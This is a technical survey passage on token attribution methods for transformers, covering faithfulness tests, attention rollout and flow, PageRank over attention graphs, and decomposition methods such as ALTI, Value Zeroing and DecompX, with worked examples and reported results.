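Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh therefore replace the important tokens with other natural text. They fine-tune a second language model as an editor. In training, the editor receives a sentence with 5–50% of its tokens masked, along with the sentence's label, and learns to restore the original.

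One test of an attribution method masks the 10% of tokens with the highest scores, and an editor model fills the gaps so that the sentence fits a different label. For example, if the method selects "wonderful" in "The film was wonderful", the editor might write "The film was dull". If the classifier's prediction doesn't flip, the test is repeated with 20% of the tokens masked, then 30%, up to 50%. The fewer tokens that have to be masked to flip the prediction, the more faithful the method.

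They first checked whether the edited text was more natural. They counted a sentence as out of distribution if the model found it less likely than 99% of 200 original sentences. The test covered two versions of Gemma-2b: an instruction-tuned model used as it is, and one fine-tuned for the classification task. These are the shares of out-of-distribution sentences for film reviews, with the range over three attribution methods:

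| How the test replaces important tokens | Instruction-tuned model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Editor (three different models) | 1–11% | 0–2% |
| Deletion | 20–81% | 0–2% |
| Blocking attention to the tokens | 63–81% | about 0% |
| Mask token | 93–99% | 0–1% |
| "Unknown" token | 97–100% | 1–2% |

The choice of replacement also changed which attribution methods looked best. For the instruction-tuned model, the three editors gave similar rankings, but the rankings from the other replacements correlated poorly. For the fine-tuned model, all the replacements gave similar rankings.

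Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh conclude that fine-tuned models tolerate corrupted text. But the low percentages may partly arise because fine-tuning weakens a model's general knowledge of language, as earlier work they cite shows, and the model needs that knowledge to assign a low probability to strange text. The similar rankings are better evidence that the replacement matters less for fine-tuned models.

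The attribution methods did not always beat random scores. On film reviews with the fine-tuned model, the smallest editor needed 44.6% of the tokens on average when it followed random scores. It needed 33.5% with the size of the gradient, 35.5% with leave-one-out (zeroing one embedding at a time), 40.5% with gradient times input and 45.7% with Integrated Gradients. With the instruction-tuned model, leave-one-out did best, at 40.8% against 44.8% for random scores. On news topics, no method consistently beat random scores with that model.

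These gaps may understate the differences, because a sentence that never flips counts as 50%. Integrated Gradients also used only five steps between the reference and the input, very few given the errors that Nguyen found with 50. An editor may also flip a prediction by exploiting a shortcut in the classifier. Still, the agreement among three editors makes this test more trustworthy than deletion for models used without fine-tuning. Its main limitation is that Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh tried it only on classification. Long generated responses have no opposite label for the editor to aim at, so papers on re-attribution still mostly rely on RISE and MAS.

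### Keeping tokens at random

Another way to disrupt the input less is to treat each token's score as a probability. Soft sufficiency keeps token $i$ with probability $s_i$ and otherwise sets its embedding to zero. Soft comprehensiveness keeps it with probability $1 - s_i$ instead. Both metrics therefore assess the whole distribution of scores and need no cut-off.

Zhao and Shan adapted them to text generation. They found that the probability of one particular next token was too sensitive, often falling almost to zero whatever the test removed. They therefore compare the probabilities of the whole vocabulary, using the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. If $D_{\text{keep}}$ and $D_{\text{remove}}$ are the distances from the original prediction after each kind of change, and $D_0$ is the distance when every embedding is zero,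 then

$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max(0,\, D_0 - D_{\text{keep}})}{D_0}, \qquad \text{Soft-NC} = \frac{D_{\text{remove}}}{D_0}$$

Higher is better for both. The N stands for "normalized", which refers to the division by $D_0$.

Huang and Chan point out a serious flaw in the sufficiency and comprehensiveness metrics. Both can improve simply because a method's scores are larger. A method with larger scores keeps more words in the sufficiency test, so the prediction stays closer to the original. It also removes more words in the comprehensiveness test, so the prediction moves further away.

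On IMDb film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, random scores beat every established method in the comparison on Soft-NS. Random scores kept 80 words on average and got 0.132, while Integrated Gradients kept 18 and got 0.089, and Value Zeroing kept 8 and got 0.032.

The correction makes all methods keep the same expected share of words, $\pi$. It raises each score to a power $\alpha$, chosen separately for each method and input so that

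$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

where $m$ is the number of tokens. Suppose one method gives three tokens scores of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3, and another gives them 0.64, 0.16 and 0.09. The rankings are the same, but the first set keeps 1.5 tokens on average and the second only 0.89. The second set is the square of the first, so setting $\alpha = 0.5$ for it makes the two identical, and they then get the same result. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve. They call the corrected metrics π-Soft-NS and π-Soft-NC.

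This changed the ranking. On the same film reviews, random scores fell to last place on π-Soft-NS for both models tested, Llama and Mistral. Value Zeroing, which had been last, came first for one model and second for the other.

The correction also casts doubt on an earlier result. ReAGent, Zhao and Shan's attribution method, repeatedly replaces random sets of tokens with words predicted by another model, RoBERTa, and raises the scores of the replaced tokens if the target's probability falls. With the uncorrected metrics, it was best in 17 of 18 averaged comparisons. With the corrected ones, it came second to last on π-Soft-NS for both models, ahead of only random scores, and was about level with random scores on π-Soft-NC. The metric alone may not explain the worse results, because Huang and Chan used different models and limited ReAGent to 32 steps per run to save time, while Zhao and Shan's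 runs took between about 110 and 360 steps on average.

Huang and Chan also proposed an attribution method of their own, Grad-ELLM. In each layer, it scores token $i$ by

$$H_i = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_c w_c\, \lambda_i\, v_{ic}\Big)$$

where $v_{ic}$ is component $c$ of the token's value vector and $w_c$ is the gradient of the target logit with respect to the same component of the attention output. The weight $\lambda_i$ is the attention similarity rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. It replaces the softmax weight, which would concentrate nearly all the importance on a few tokens. Grad-ELLM then combines the scores from several layers.

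Grad-ELLM had the best average π-Soft-NC on both models, but the evidence is weak. It led the next method, DeepLIFT, by 0.520 to 0.517 on one model and by 0.919 to 0.887 on the other. The 0.919 average depends heavily on BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions where values went above 2. Over the other four datasets, Grad-ELLM averaged 0.55, slightly less than attention and Value Zeroing (both 0.57). Huang and Chan also chose Grad-ELLM's number of layers for each dataset and model using the same metrics on which they then compared the methods, and they did not tune the other methods this way. No method clearly led on π-Soft-NS.

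Most methods beat random scores only when the test kept more than about half the words. Huang and Chan don't know whether the model needs that much context or whether the methods put the top tokens in the wrong order. The corrected metrics still set embeddings to zero, which a model never encounters in ordinary text.

### What the test replaces and what it scores

Some attribution methods already depend on a choice of replacement tokens. Liang and colleagues compute their scores against a reference in which end-of-sequence tokens replace the prompt tokens under study. A deletion test that used the same replacement would give these scores an advantage over attention weights, which have no reference. A fairer comparison would repeat the test with several replacements and check whether the methods rank the same way each time.

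It also matters which part of the output is scored. Liang and colleagues measure the log-probability of the whole response, including its reasoning and the end-of-sequence token. Zhao and Shan score a single word in the Tennessee task, but in open-ended generation they score every fifth token and average the results.

The pen example above shows why this can change the outcome. If the test deletes the "3" from the prompt and keeps the response fixed, the log-probability of the whole response falls sharply, because the prompt no longer contains the "3" that appears in the response. The probability of the final "7" hardly falls, because the model can still copy it. A test that scores only the answer would therefore give little credit to a method that correctly traced the answer back to the "3" in the prompt.

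Scoring the whole response avoids this, but if the reasoning has 500 tokens and the answer has 2, the reasoning can dominate the total. A method can then score well by finding whatever affects the wording of the reasoning. Letting the model write a new response after each deletion would capture the effect on the answer more directly. However, it would take far more compute, and the new response might differ in ways that make it hard to compare with the original.

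### Training a student model

Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, evaluate attribution scores without removing anything from the input. They reason that scores that capture how a model relates its input to its output should help another model reproduce that output.

One experiment used two trained translation models as teachers and computed how much each source word mattered to each word of the translation. It then trained smaller student models from scratch on 220,000 sentence pairs per language pair and inserted these scores into the students' attention by adding, multiplying, averaging or replacing. The translations were evaluated with BLEU, which measures how many word sequences overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

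The gains were enormous when the scores went into the encoder, the part of the model that reads the source sentence. These are the results for German to English with the first teacher, Marian-MT, when the student multiplied its own attention values by the scores:

| Scores given to the student | BLEU |
|---|---|
| None | 25.8 |
| Gradient SHAP | 29.1 |
| Gradient times input | 33.7 |
| Integrated Gradients | 35.4 |
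| Gradient times activation in the last encoder layer | 37.7 |
| Value Zeroing | 45.8 |
| Attention | 45.8 |

French and Arabic gave broadly similar rankings. With the other teacher, mBART, Value Zeroing was best throughout. It reached 63.0 for French, compared with 27.1 without scores.

In the main experiment, however, Nourbakhsh and colleagues computed the scores from the correct translation and gave them to the students at test time too. The students therefore had information about the target sentence that a real translation system wouldn't have. Nourbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge this and use the BLEU values only to compare attribution methods. Even so, a method could rank highly because its scores contain more information about the target sentence, rather than because they describe the teacher's computation more faithfully.

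The ranking also depended on how the scores were inserted. For German with mBART, multiplying by attention scores gave 39.0 BLEU, second only to Value Zeroing. Adding the same scores gave 25.0, below the 26.1 of a student with no scores, while adding the last-layer gradient scores gave 29.8. Nourbakhsh and colleagues suggest that mBART's attention was less useful because it put high weights on the last source token. When the scores were inserted into cross-attention, which gives the student access to the source as it generates the translation, most combinations made the translations worse, and the largest gain was 4.7 points. They suspect that the scores stop matching once the student generates a word that differs from the reference.

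Nourbakhsh and colleagues also trained a separate transformer, the Attributor, to predict the scores from a sentence and its translation. The better it reproduced a method's highest scores, the more those scores helped the student. Attention scores were the easiest to reproduce. Attention may therefore have succeeded partly because its scores have a form that a transformer can easily learn and use. If so, the test measures how useful the scores are to a student more than how faithful they are to the teacher.

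## Tracing attention weights back through the layers

In a late layer, an attention weight applies to a position whose vector already mixes information from several tokens. If we know how the earlier layers mixed them, we can redistribute the weight among those tokens. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposes two ways of doing this using only the attention weights. Attention rollout treats each weight as the proportion of information that moved between two positions, while attention flow treats it as an upper limit on that amount.

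### Attention rollout

Rollout first averages the heads in each layer. This gives a matrix $W_\ell$ whose row $i$ holds the weights that position $i$ puts on every position. It then mixes this matrix equally with the identity matrix $I$, which stands for the residual connection, and multiplies the results for all $L$ layers:

$$A_\ell = 0.5\,W_\ell + 0.5\,I, \qquad R = A_L A_{L-1} \cdots A_1$$

The entry $R_{ij}$ is the score of input token $j$ for position $i$ in the last layer. The matrix product computes this score by multiplying the weights along each path from $i$ back to $j$ and adding the results. Every row of $A_\ell$ sums to 1, so rollout keeps the total score for each position at 1.

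Take two tokens and two layers:

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.2 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.4 & 0.6 \\ 0.6 & 0.4 \end{pmatrix}$$

In the last layer, position 1 puts 0.6 of its weight on position 2 and 0.4 on itself, so raw attention favours token 2. Mixing in the identity gives

$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.75 & 0.25 \\ 0.1 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.3 \\ 0.3 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix}$$

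For position 1, the score of token 1 is 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.555, and the score of token 2 is 0.7 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.445. Rollout therefore ranks token 1 higher.

Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods on a small six-layer classifier that predicts whether the next verb should be singular or plural, for example after "the key to the cabinets". They measured each token's importance by replacing it with an unknown-word token and recording the change in the probability of the correct class. They then compared these measurements with the scores for the classification token, a special token whose final vector the classifier uses. These are the average rank correlations over 2,000 sentences:

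| Scores computed up to | Raw attention | Rollout | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Layer 3 | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| Layer 6 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

In the last layer, rollout and flow are both far better than raw attention. But raw attention in the first layer does almost as well as rollout through all six, so the first layer's weights would have been nearly enough on this task. The gains also nearly disappeared on a pretrained model. For DistilBERT classifying the sentiment of 100 film-review sentences, the last-layer correlations with input gradients were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

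### The weight of the residual connection

The factor of 0.5 comes from a simplified model of a layer. Abnar and Zuidema write the layer's output as $V + WV = (W + I)V$, where the rows of $V$ are the vectors entering the layer. Each row of $W + I$ sums to 2, so they halve the matrix to make each row sum to 1. This assumes that the attention block copies vectors unchanged, but the block also multiplies them by $W_V W_O$, which can make its output much larger or smaller than the vector on the residual connection. If the output is much smaller, the identity should have more than half the weight.

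With a general weight $r$ on the identity, $A_\ell = (1-r)W_\ell + rI$, and the score of token 1 in the example becomes $0.32 + 0.26r + 0.42r^2$:

| Weight on the residual connection | Token 1 | Token 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| 0.5 | 0.555 | 0.445 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The two tokens swap ranks at about $r = 0.41$, so rollout disagrees with raw attention here because of the assumed residual weight. Without a residual term, tracing the weights back through the first layer would have favoured token 2 even more strongly. Qiang and colleagues cite a finding that about three times as much information passes through BERT's residual connection as through its heads, which suggests a value of $r$ nearer 0.75.

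The choice of $r$ matters more in deep models. A path that stays at one position through residual connections alone has weight $r^L$ after $L$ layers. With 12 layers, that weight is 0.02% for $r = 0.5$ and 3.2% for $r = 0.75$, so a larger $r$ keeps more of each position's importance on its own token.

In the verb experiment, rollout's scores after one layer are the raw attention scores halved, with 0.5 added to the classification token's own score. Halving doesn't change the order of the other tokens, so the fall in correlation from 0.69 to 0.32 must come from the classification token moving up the ranking. The added score shrinks as more layers are multiplied in, which may explain part of rollout's later improvement.

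### Attention flow

Attention flow uses the same graph, with one node for each position in each layer, but treats the weights in $A_\ell$ as edge capacities. A token's score is the maximum flow between it and the chosen position in the last layer. Whatever flow enters an intermediate node must leave it, and no edge may carry more than its capacity. A path can therefore carry only as much as its lowest-capacity edge, and paths that share an edge must share its capacity.

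In the example, up to 0.7 can travel from position 1 in the last layer to token 1 through position 1 in the middle layer, because the edges on that route have capacities of 0.7 and 0.75. Another 0.1 can travel through position 2, where the edges have capacities of 0.3 and 0.1, so token 1 scores 0.8. For token 2, the two routes carry 0.25 and 0.3, which gives 0.55. Each token's score is calculated separately with the full capacity of every edge available, so flow does not conserve the total, and the scores sum to 1.35 instead of 1.

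Abnar and Zuidema found that flow tends to spread importance over a set of tokens, while rollout concentrates it on fewer. They consider flow, the looser method, more reliable because the strict proportions in rollout rest on many simplifications. But flow is much slower, so Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) left it out of their experiments in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, which combines relevance scores with gradients.

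### Whether flows are Shapley values

*Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2021) gives theoretical support for attention flow by proving that a token's flow is its Shapley value under three conditions. All the scored tokens must be in the same layer. The payoff of a group of tokens, which is the quantity that the Shapley values divide, must be the flow that passes through its members. This flow must be calculated once on the whole graph, not recalculated for each group.

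The proof assumes that blocking one token leaves the flow through the others unchanged. Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022), in *Attention Flows for General Transformers*, object that tokens in the same layer can compete for capacity further along. In the two-token example, token 1 could receive 0.8 on its own and token 2 could receive 0.55, but only 0.7 + 0.3 = 1 can leave position 1 in the last layer. If we recalculate the maximum flow for each group of tokens, token 1 adds 0.8 when it comes first and 1 − 0.55 = 0.45 when it comes second. Its Shapley value is the average, 0.625, and token 2 gets 0.375.

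A single calculation for both tokens need not give those values. The total of 1 can be divided in many ways, with anything from 0.45 to 0.8 going to token 1, and each of these is a maximum flow. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht built the graph once with its edges pointing forwards and once with them pointing backwards, which should make no difference, and got different token scores for every sentence they tried. The term they add to make the solution unique is a penalty for each edge $e$ with flow $f_e$ and capacity $u_e$:

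$$-\mu \sum_e \big(\log f_e + \log(u_e - f_e)\big)$$

The penalty grows without limit as an edge nears empty or full, and exactly one flow minimises the combined objective. A small $\mu$ keeps the total flow close to the maximum.

Even with unique scores, the Shapley result provides very little information. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht define a group's payoff as the sum of its members' outflows in that one fixed solution, so each token adds its own outflow in every order and its Shapley value must equal that outflow. The same would be true of any list of numbers. Metzger and colleagues calculate a separate maximum flow for each token, add these up to get a group's payoff, and call the resulting correspondence trivial.

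Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also proved that raw attention weights and rollout scores cannot be Shapley values. But that proof assumes that a missing token's attention moves to the remaining tokens, while their proof for attention flow keeps everything fixed. If the weights were kept fixed, they would also qualify as Shapley values.

### PageRank on the attention graph

PageRank is the algorithm Google's founders designed to rank web pages by the links between them. In *PR-XAI*, Azarkhalili, Li and Libbrecht (2026) apply it to a graph with one node for each token at each layer. Each edge's weight is the attention weight, its gradient or the product of the two, averaged over the heads. The gradient is the slope of the model's output with respect to that attention weight, and negative values are set to zero. PR-AG, the version that uses the product, works best.

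PageRank imagines a walker moving through the graph. At each step, the walker follows an edge with probability $\alpha = 0.85$, choosing heavier edges more often, and otherwise jumps to a random node. If $x$ holds the probability of finding the walker at each node, the update is

$$x^{(k+1)} = \alpha P x^{(k)} + (1-\alpha)v$$

where $P$ holds the probabilities of moving along each edge and $v$ is uniform. Repeating this leads to a stable $x$, which supplies the scores. For the sentence "It is cute." in DistilBERT, there are six tokens, including two special ones and the full stop, and seven levels of nodes, so $P$ is a 42 × 42 matrix.

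Azarkhalili and colleagues argue that the walk captures indirect influence along paths of every length. Their algorithm gives some reason to doubt this, because it assigns each edge the same weight in both directions before turning the weights into probabilities. If the graph is connected, a walk without random jumps would then visit each node in proportion to the total weight of its edges, so an input token's score would depend only on the first layer. The random jumps change this result by an amount that depends on the graph.

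The main experiments used BERT models with 12 layers, fine-tuned on five text classification datasets, and up to 5,000 test examples from each. The test masked the top 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of tokens and averaged the fall in the probability of the predicted label. Higher is better. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht had earlier reported the same measure for flow methods:

| Method | SST2 | IMDB | Yelp | Amazon | AG News |
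|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.348 | 0.329 | 0.383 | 0.353 | 0.301 |
| Rollout | 0.322 | 0.354 | 0.260 | 0.304 | 0.249 |
| Flow, attention only | 0.371 | 0.313 | 0.398 | 0.388 | 0.352 |
| PageRank, attention only | 0.372 | 0.361 | 0.394 | 0.387 | 0.381 |
| Flow, attention × gradient | 0.427 | 0.498 | 0.429 | 0.439 | 0.398 |
| PageRank, attention × gradient (PR-AG) | 0.412 | 0.380 | 0.437 | 0.443 | 0.402 |
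| Best other method | 0.405 | 0.371 | 0.443 | 0.434 | 0.396 |

Rollout did worse than raw attention on four of the five datasets, which is hard to reconcile with its success on the verb task. In its own paper's comparison, PR-AG beat every other method except on Yelp, where a relevance method came first. Azarkhalili and colleagues attribute the Yelp result to the mix of praise and criticism in the reviews.

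The comparison leaves out the flow method with gradients, although two of the three authors had published it the year before. That method scored higher than PR-AG on SST2 and IMDB, by a wide margin on IMDB (0.498 against 0.380), and slightly lower on the other three datasets. The two papers report identical figures for the 11 methods they share, so their scores are probably comparable.

Much of the improvement seems to come from the gradients. Adding them raised the PageRank scores by 0.02 to 0.06. AttCAT, which combines attention and gradients without tracing paths through a graph, came within 0.016 of PR-AG on every dataset.

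The evidence that PR-AG helps with long texts is also modest. Azarkhalili and colleagues grouped IMDB reviews by length and used ModernBERT, a newer model that accepts longer inputs. PR-AG's lead over KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP, grew from 0.005 in the shortest group to 0.020 in the longest. In another test, they added 100 to 200 tokens of neutral text to each side of the reviews. 71% of PR-AG's top tokens were in the original review, compared with 68% for AttCAT, 67% for KernelSHAP and 61% for raw attention.

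### Models that generate text

These experiments used encoders, in which every position can attend to every other. In a model that generates text, no position can attend to later ones, so the first token can attend only to itself. Importance that reaches the first token during rollout therefore stays there. Suppose three tokens each attend equally to every token they can attend to. After two layers, rollout for the third position gives the tokens 0.32, 0.24 and 0.44. After 12 layers, the first token has 0.94 of the importance, although no head gave it more weight than the other tokens available to it.

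Abnar and Zuidema warned about this bias and recommended correcting for the number of positions each token can attend to. Metzger and colleagues extend attention flow to such models by rescaling each token's flow according to its position, aiming to give tokens equal scores when attention is uniform. Azarkhalili and colleagues say that PR-XAI can't yet handle these models because one-way attention would skew its scores too.

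### What the attention graph leaves out

Plain rollout does not depend on the target. For a film review, it gives the same token scores whether we ask why the classifier chose "positive" or why it didn't choose "negative". Flow and PageRank also ignore the target when they use only attention weights. Adding gradients makes the scores depend on the target, since gradients measure how a particular output responds to each attention weight.

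These methods also do not show whether a token raises or lowers a prediction's score, because attention weights are never negative and the gradient-based versions of flow and PageRank set negative values to zero.

None of the graphs includes the value vectors, so rollout passes a lot of importance through a large attention weight even when the vector it multiplies is tiny. A gradient with respect to the attention weight does reflect the value vector, because changing the weight has little effect when the vector is tiny. The graphs also omit the feed-forward blocks, which can amplify or cancel what a head has copied. The two gradient-based methods have no separate edge for the residual connection, so they don't have to choose a weight for it.

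## Splitting each token's vector into contributions from the input

A head adds the vector $\sum_j a_{ij} f(x_j)$ to position $i$, where $j$ ranges over the source tokens and $f(x_j) = x_j W_V W_O$. Attention graphs keep only the weights $a_{ij}$. If we keep the vectors $f(x_j)$ too, we can measure how much each source token added. The residual connection adds its own vector to the same sum, so we don't have to assume a weight for it, whereas rollout does.

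### Weight times vector length

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, score each source token by the length of its weighted vector, $\lVert a_{ij} f(x_j) \rVert$. Suppose a head reads three tokens and the vectors have only two components:

| Source token | Weight | $f(x_j)$ | Weighted vector | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| separator | 0.5 | (0.2, 0) | (0.1, 0) | 0.10 |
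| "good" | 0.25 | (8, 4) | (2, 1) | 2.24 |
| "but" | 0.25 | (−4, 4) | (−1, 1) | 1.41 |

The separator has half the weight, but the sum is (1.1, 2) with it and (1, 2) without it.

Kobayashi and colleagues found the same pattern in BERT on 992 passages from Wikipedia. Separators had large weights and short vectors, with a rank correlation of −0.69 between the two. The correlation was weaker for the classification token (−0.34) and for commas and full stops (−0.25), and close to zero for all other tokens (−0.06). This fits an earlier suggestion that heads attend to the separator when they have nothing useful to add.

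Accounting for vector length also lowers the importance assigned to common words. Rarer words had longer vectors (rank correlation 0.75), while attention weights were unrelated to word frequency (0.06). The correction is modest for most tokens because vector lengths were typically 0.78 to 1.22 times the head's average.

### The residual connection and normalisation

In 2021, Kobayashi and colleagues extended the sum to the whole attention block. Layer normalisation seems to prevent this, because it divides by a standard deviation that depends on the whole vector. But once the model has run, that standard deviation is a known number $\sigma_i$. Dividing every part by it gives parts that add up to the block's output $y_i$, apart from the learned biases:

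$$T_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sigma_i}\Big(\sum_h a^h_{ij}\, x_j W^h_V W^h_O + [i=j]\, x_i\Big) L$$

Here $h$ runs over the heads, and the matrix $L$ subtracts the mean and applies the learned scaling. The term $[i=j]\,x_i$ assigns the residual vector to the position's own token.

*GlobEnc* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2022) adds the layer's second residual connection and second normalisation, which come after the feed-forward block in BERT, but skips the feed-forward block itself. It turns the vector lengths into one matrix per layer and multiplies the matrices as rollout does. The two normalisations turned out to counteract each other, so including only one distorts the scores.

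Vector length ignores direction. In the example above, "but" cancels half of what "good" adds to the first component, yet its length counts in full. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, therefore compare each part with the output. Their method, ALTI, uses the score

$$c_{ij} = \frac{\max\big(0,\ \lVert y_i\rVert_1 - \lVert y_i - T_{ij}\rVert_1\big)}{\sum_k \max\big(0,\ \lVert y_i\rVert_1 - \lVert y_i - T_{ik}\rVert_1\big)}$$

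where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute components. Ordinary length squares the components, so the few abnormally large ones in transformer vectors would dominate it.

The vector $y_i - T_{ij}$ is the output without source $j$, so the numerator measures how much shorter the output becomes when we remove that source. In the example, the output (1.1, 2) has a length of 3.1 by this measure. Without "good" it is (−0.9, 1), which is 1.2 shorter. Without the separator it is 0.1 shorter. Without "but" it is (2.1, 1), whose length is still 3.1, so "but" gets a score of 0 even though it substantially changed the output's direction. ALTI can therefore give a score of 0 to a token that redirects a vector without lengthening it.

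ALTI still did much better than earlier methods when Ferrando and colleagues deleted the top-scoring tokens from BERT's input. These are the average drops in the predicted label's probability after deleting 0, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of the tokens (higher is better):

| Method | SST-2 | Yelp | IMDB | Verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.074 | 0.076 | 0.090 | 0.108 |
| GlobEnc | 0.174 | 0.118 | 0.207 | 0.251 |
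| Best gradient method | 0.223 | 0.111 | 0.214 | 0.317 |
| ALTI | 0.317 | 0.255 | 0.308 | 0.372 |

GlobEnc and ALTI multiply matrices across layers, as rollout does, so their improvement over rollout comes from what the matrices contain. How they measure a contribution seems to matter as much as which parts of the layer they include. GlobEnc covers more of the layer than ALTI but scores lower on all four datasets, and it scores below the best gradient method on three of them.

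### Blanking one value vector

Mohebbi, Zuidema and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, avoid splitting the output at all. Their method, Value Zeroing, sets the value vector of one source token to zero in every head and runs the rest of the layer, including the feed-forward block. If $\tilde{x}_i$ is the layer's normal output and $\tilde{x}_i^{\neg j}$ is the output without source $j$, the score is the cosine distance between them:

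$$C_{ij} = 1 - \cos\big(\tilde{x}_i^{\neg j},\ \tilde{x}_i\big)$$

Value Zeroing leaves the attention weights unchanged because removing the token would make the head redistribute its weight over the other tokens, and the score would mix the effect of that redistribution with the effect of losing the token's value vector. If we apply the formula directly to the sums in the earlier example, "good" gets 0.67, "but" gets 0.19 and the separator gets less than 0.001. Value Zeroing therefore captures the change of direction that ALTI misses.

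Mohebbi and colleagues tested the scores on sentences in which one word determines the correct form of another. In "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", the word "pictures" requires "do" instead of "does". They hid the verb from BERT, blanked out each remaining token in turn and recorded the fall in the correct form's probability. These are the rank correlations between the falls and the scores, which they combined across layers by matrix multiplication:

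| Method | Pre-trained BERT | Fine-tuned BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | −0.10 | −0.07 |
| Vector length | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Vector length with residual connection | 0.03 | −0.05 |
| Vector length with residual connection and normalisation | −0.08 | −0.17 |
| GlobEnc | −0.01 | −0.09 |
| ALTI | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.26 | 0.31 |

Including more of the layer made the length-based scores worse. Mohebbi and colleagues suggest that this happens because the residual vector is usually the longest and dominates the comparison, and assigning it to the position's own token ignores the context that earlier layers added to it.

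Even the best correlation is weak, and the test suits Value Zeroing because both blank out one token at a time. In *NormXLogit*, Abbasi, Modarres and Pilehvar (2025) found that Value Zeroing did poorly on film reviews when they masked growing shares of the text. They blame the multiplication across layers, and say the method misses redundant evidence because it considers each token separately. But Value Zeroing did well on Huang and Chan's corrected sufficiency test with Llama and Mistral, so how well it does depends heavily on the test and the model.

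### Carrying the vectors to the prediction

Methods that multiply matrices lose information because they reduce each vector to a single number at every layer. Suppose one input token contributes (2, 0) to one position and (−2, 0) to another, and a head in the next layer adds the two positions with equal weight. The contributions cancel, but these methods would count both as positive numbers and give the token a substantial score.

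DecompX, a method by Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, keeps the vectors. At every layer, it writes each position's vector as a sum with one part for each input token $k$:

$$x_i = \sum_k x_{i\leftarrow k}$$

At the input, a position's own token has the whole embedding and all the other parts are zero. The attention block then processes the parts separately:

$$z_{i\leftarrow k} = \sum_h \sum_j a^h_{ij}\, x_{j\leftarrow k} W^h_V W^h_O$$

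The residual connection adds $x_{i\leftarrow k}$ to this, and normalisation divides the result by the known standard deviation.

The learned biases belong to no token, but without them the parts would not add up to the model's actual vectors. DecompX therefore divides each bias $b$ among the parts in proportion to $|b \cdot z_{i\leftarrow k}|$, which gives the largest shares to parts that are long and point in nearly the same or the opposite direction as the bias. Modarressi and colleagues chose this rule after preliminary experiments and acknowledge that others are possible.

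After the last layer, DecompX passes each input token's contribution to the classification token's vector through the classifier's output layer. This gives every token a positive or negative score for each label, and the scores for a label add up to its logit. Rollout, GlobEnc and ALTI give only positive scores, and these are the same for all labels.

### Splitting a feed-forward block

Attention is easy to split once we hold the weights fixed, because the rest of the calculation is linear. A neuron in the feed-forward block computes $g(u)$, where $g$ is non-linear and $u = \sum_k u_k$ is a sum of contributions from the tokens. There are many ways to divide $g(u)$ among the tokens. DecompX multiplies every contribution by the same slope:

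$$g(u) = \sum_k \theta\, u_k, \qquad \theta = \frac{g(u)}{u}$$

The parts then add up exactly to the neuron's real output, but so do the parts from other rules. Take a ReLU neuron, which outputs $u$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise, and suppose that two tokens contribute to it:

| Contributions to $u$ | Output | Split with one slope | Shapley split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and −1 | 2 | 3 and −1 | 2.5 and −0.5 |
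| 3 and −4 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 1.5 and −1.5 |

In the bottom row, the second token switched the neuron off. Without it, the output would have been 3. The Shapley split shows that the two tokens oppose each other, while the single slope assigns both a contribution of zero.

Modarressi and colleagues say they chose the single slope because it is exact and takes little computation. They accept that giving each contribution its own slope might capture more of the function's behaviour, but say this would need more thorough justification. Their rule also assumes that the function never falls as its input rises. GELU, which BERT commonly uses, breaks this assumption slightly for negative inputs.

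The main evidence for the single slope is that DecompX as a whole does well in faithfulness tests. Modarressi and colleagues report that it consistently beat gradient methods and earlier vector-based methods, and the results of the comparison by Abbasi and colleagues below agree. This evidence is indirect because a good result for the whole method doesn't show whether the single slope is better than another exact split. Value Zeroing avoids the choice by running the feed-forward block unchanged, but the sum of its scores has no meaning.

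### Tracing a logit in language models

Most of these methods were designed for encoders such as BERT. For models that generate text, *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) combines ALTI with the fact that a logit is a sum of contributions from the model's components. In each layer, the attention block's output contains one vector $T_{tj}$ for each earlier position $j$, where $t$ is the position making the prediction. Multiplying this vector by the output column $U_w$ for a candidate token $w$ gives the amount that position $j$ adds to or subtracts from the logit of $w$.

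Each position's vector is a mixture of input tokens, so ALTI-Logit uses ALTI's proportions to divide the amount that position adds to the predicted token's logit. In the paper's example, the model predicts "time", and two positions in one layer add 10 and 4 to the logit of "time". The token "upon" makes up half of the first position's vector and a quarter of the second's, so it receives 10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6. Adding these amounts over all layers gives the token's final score.

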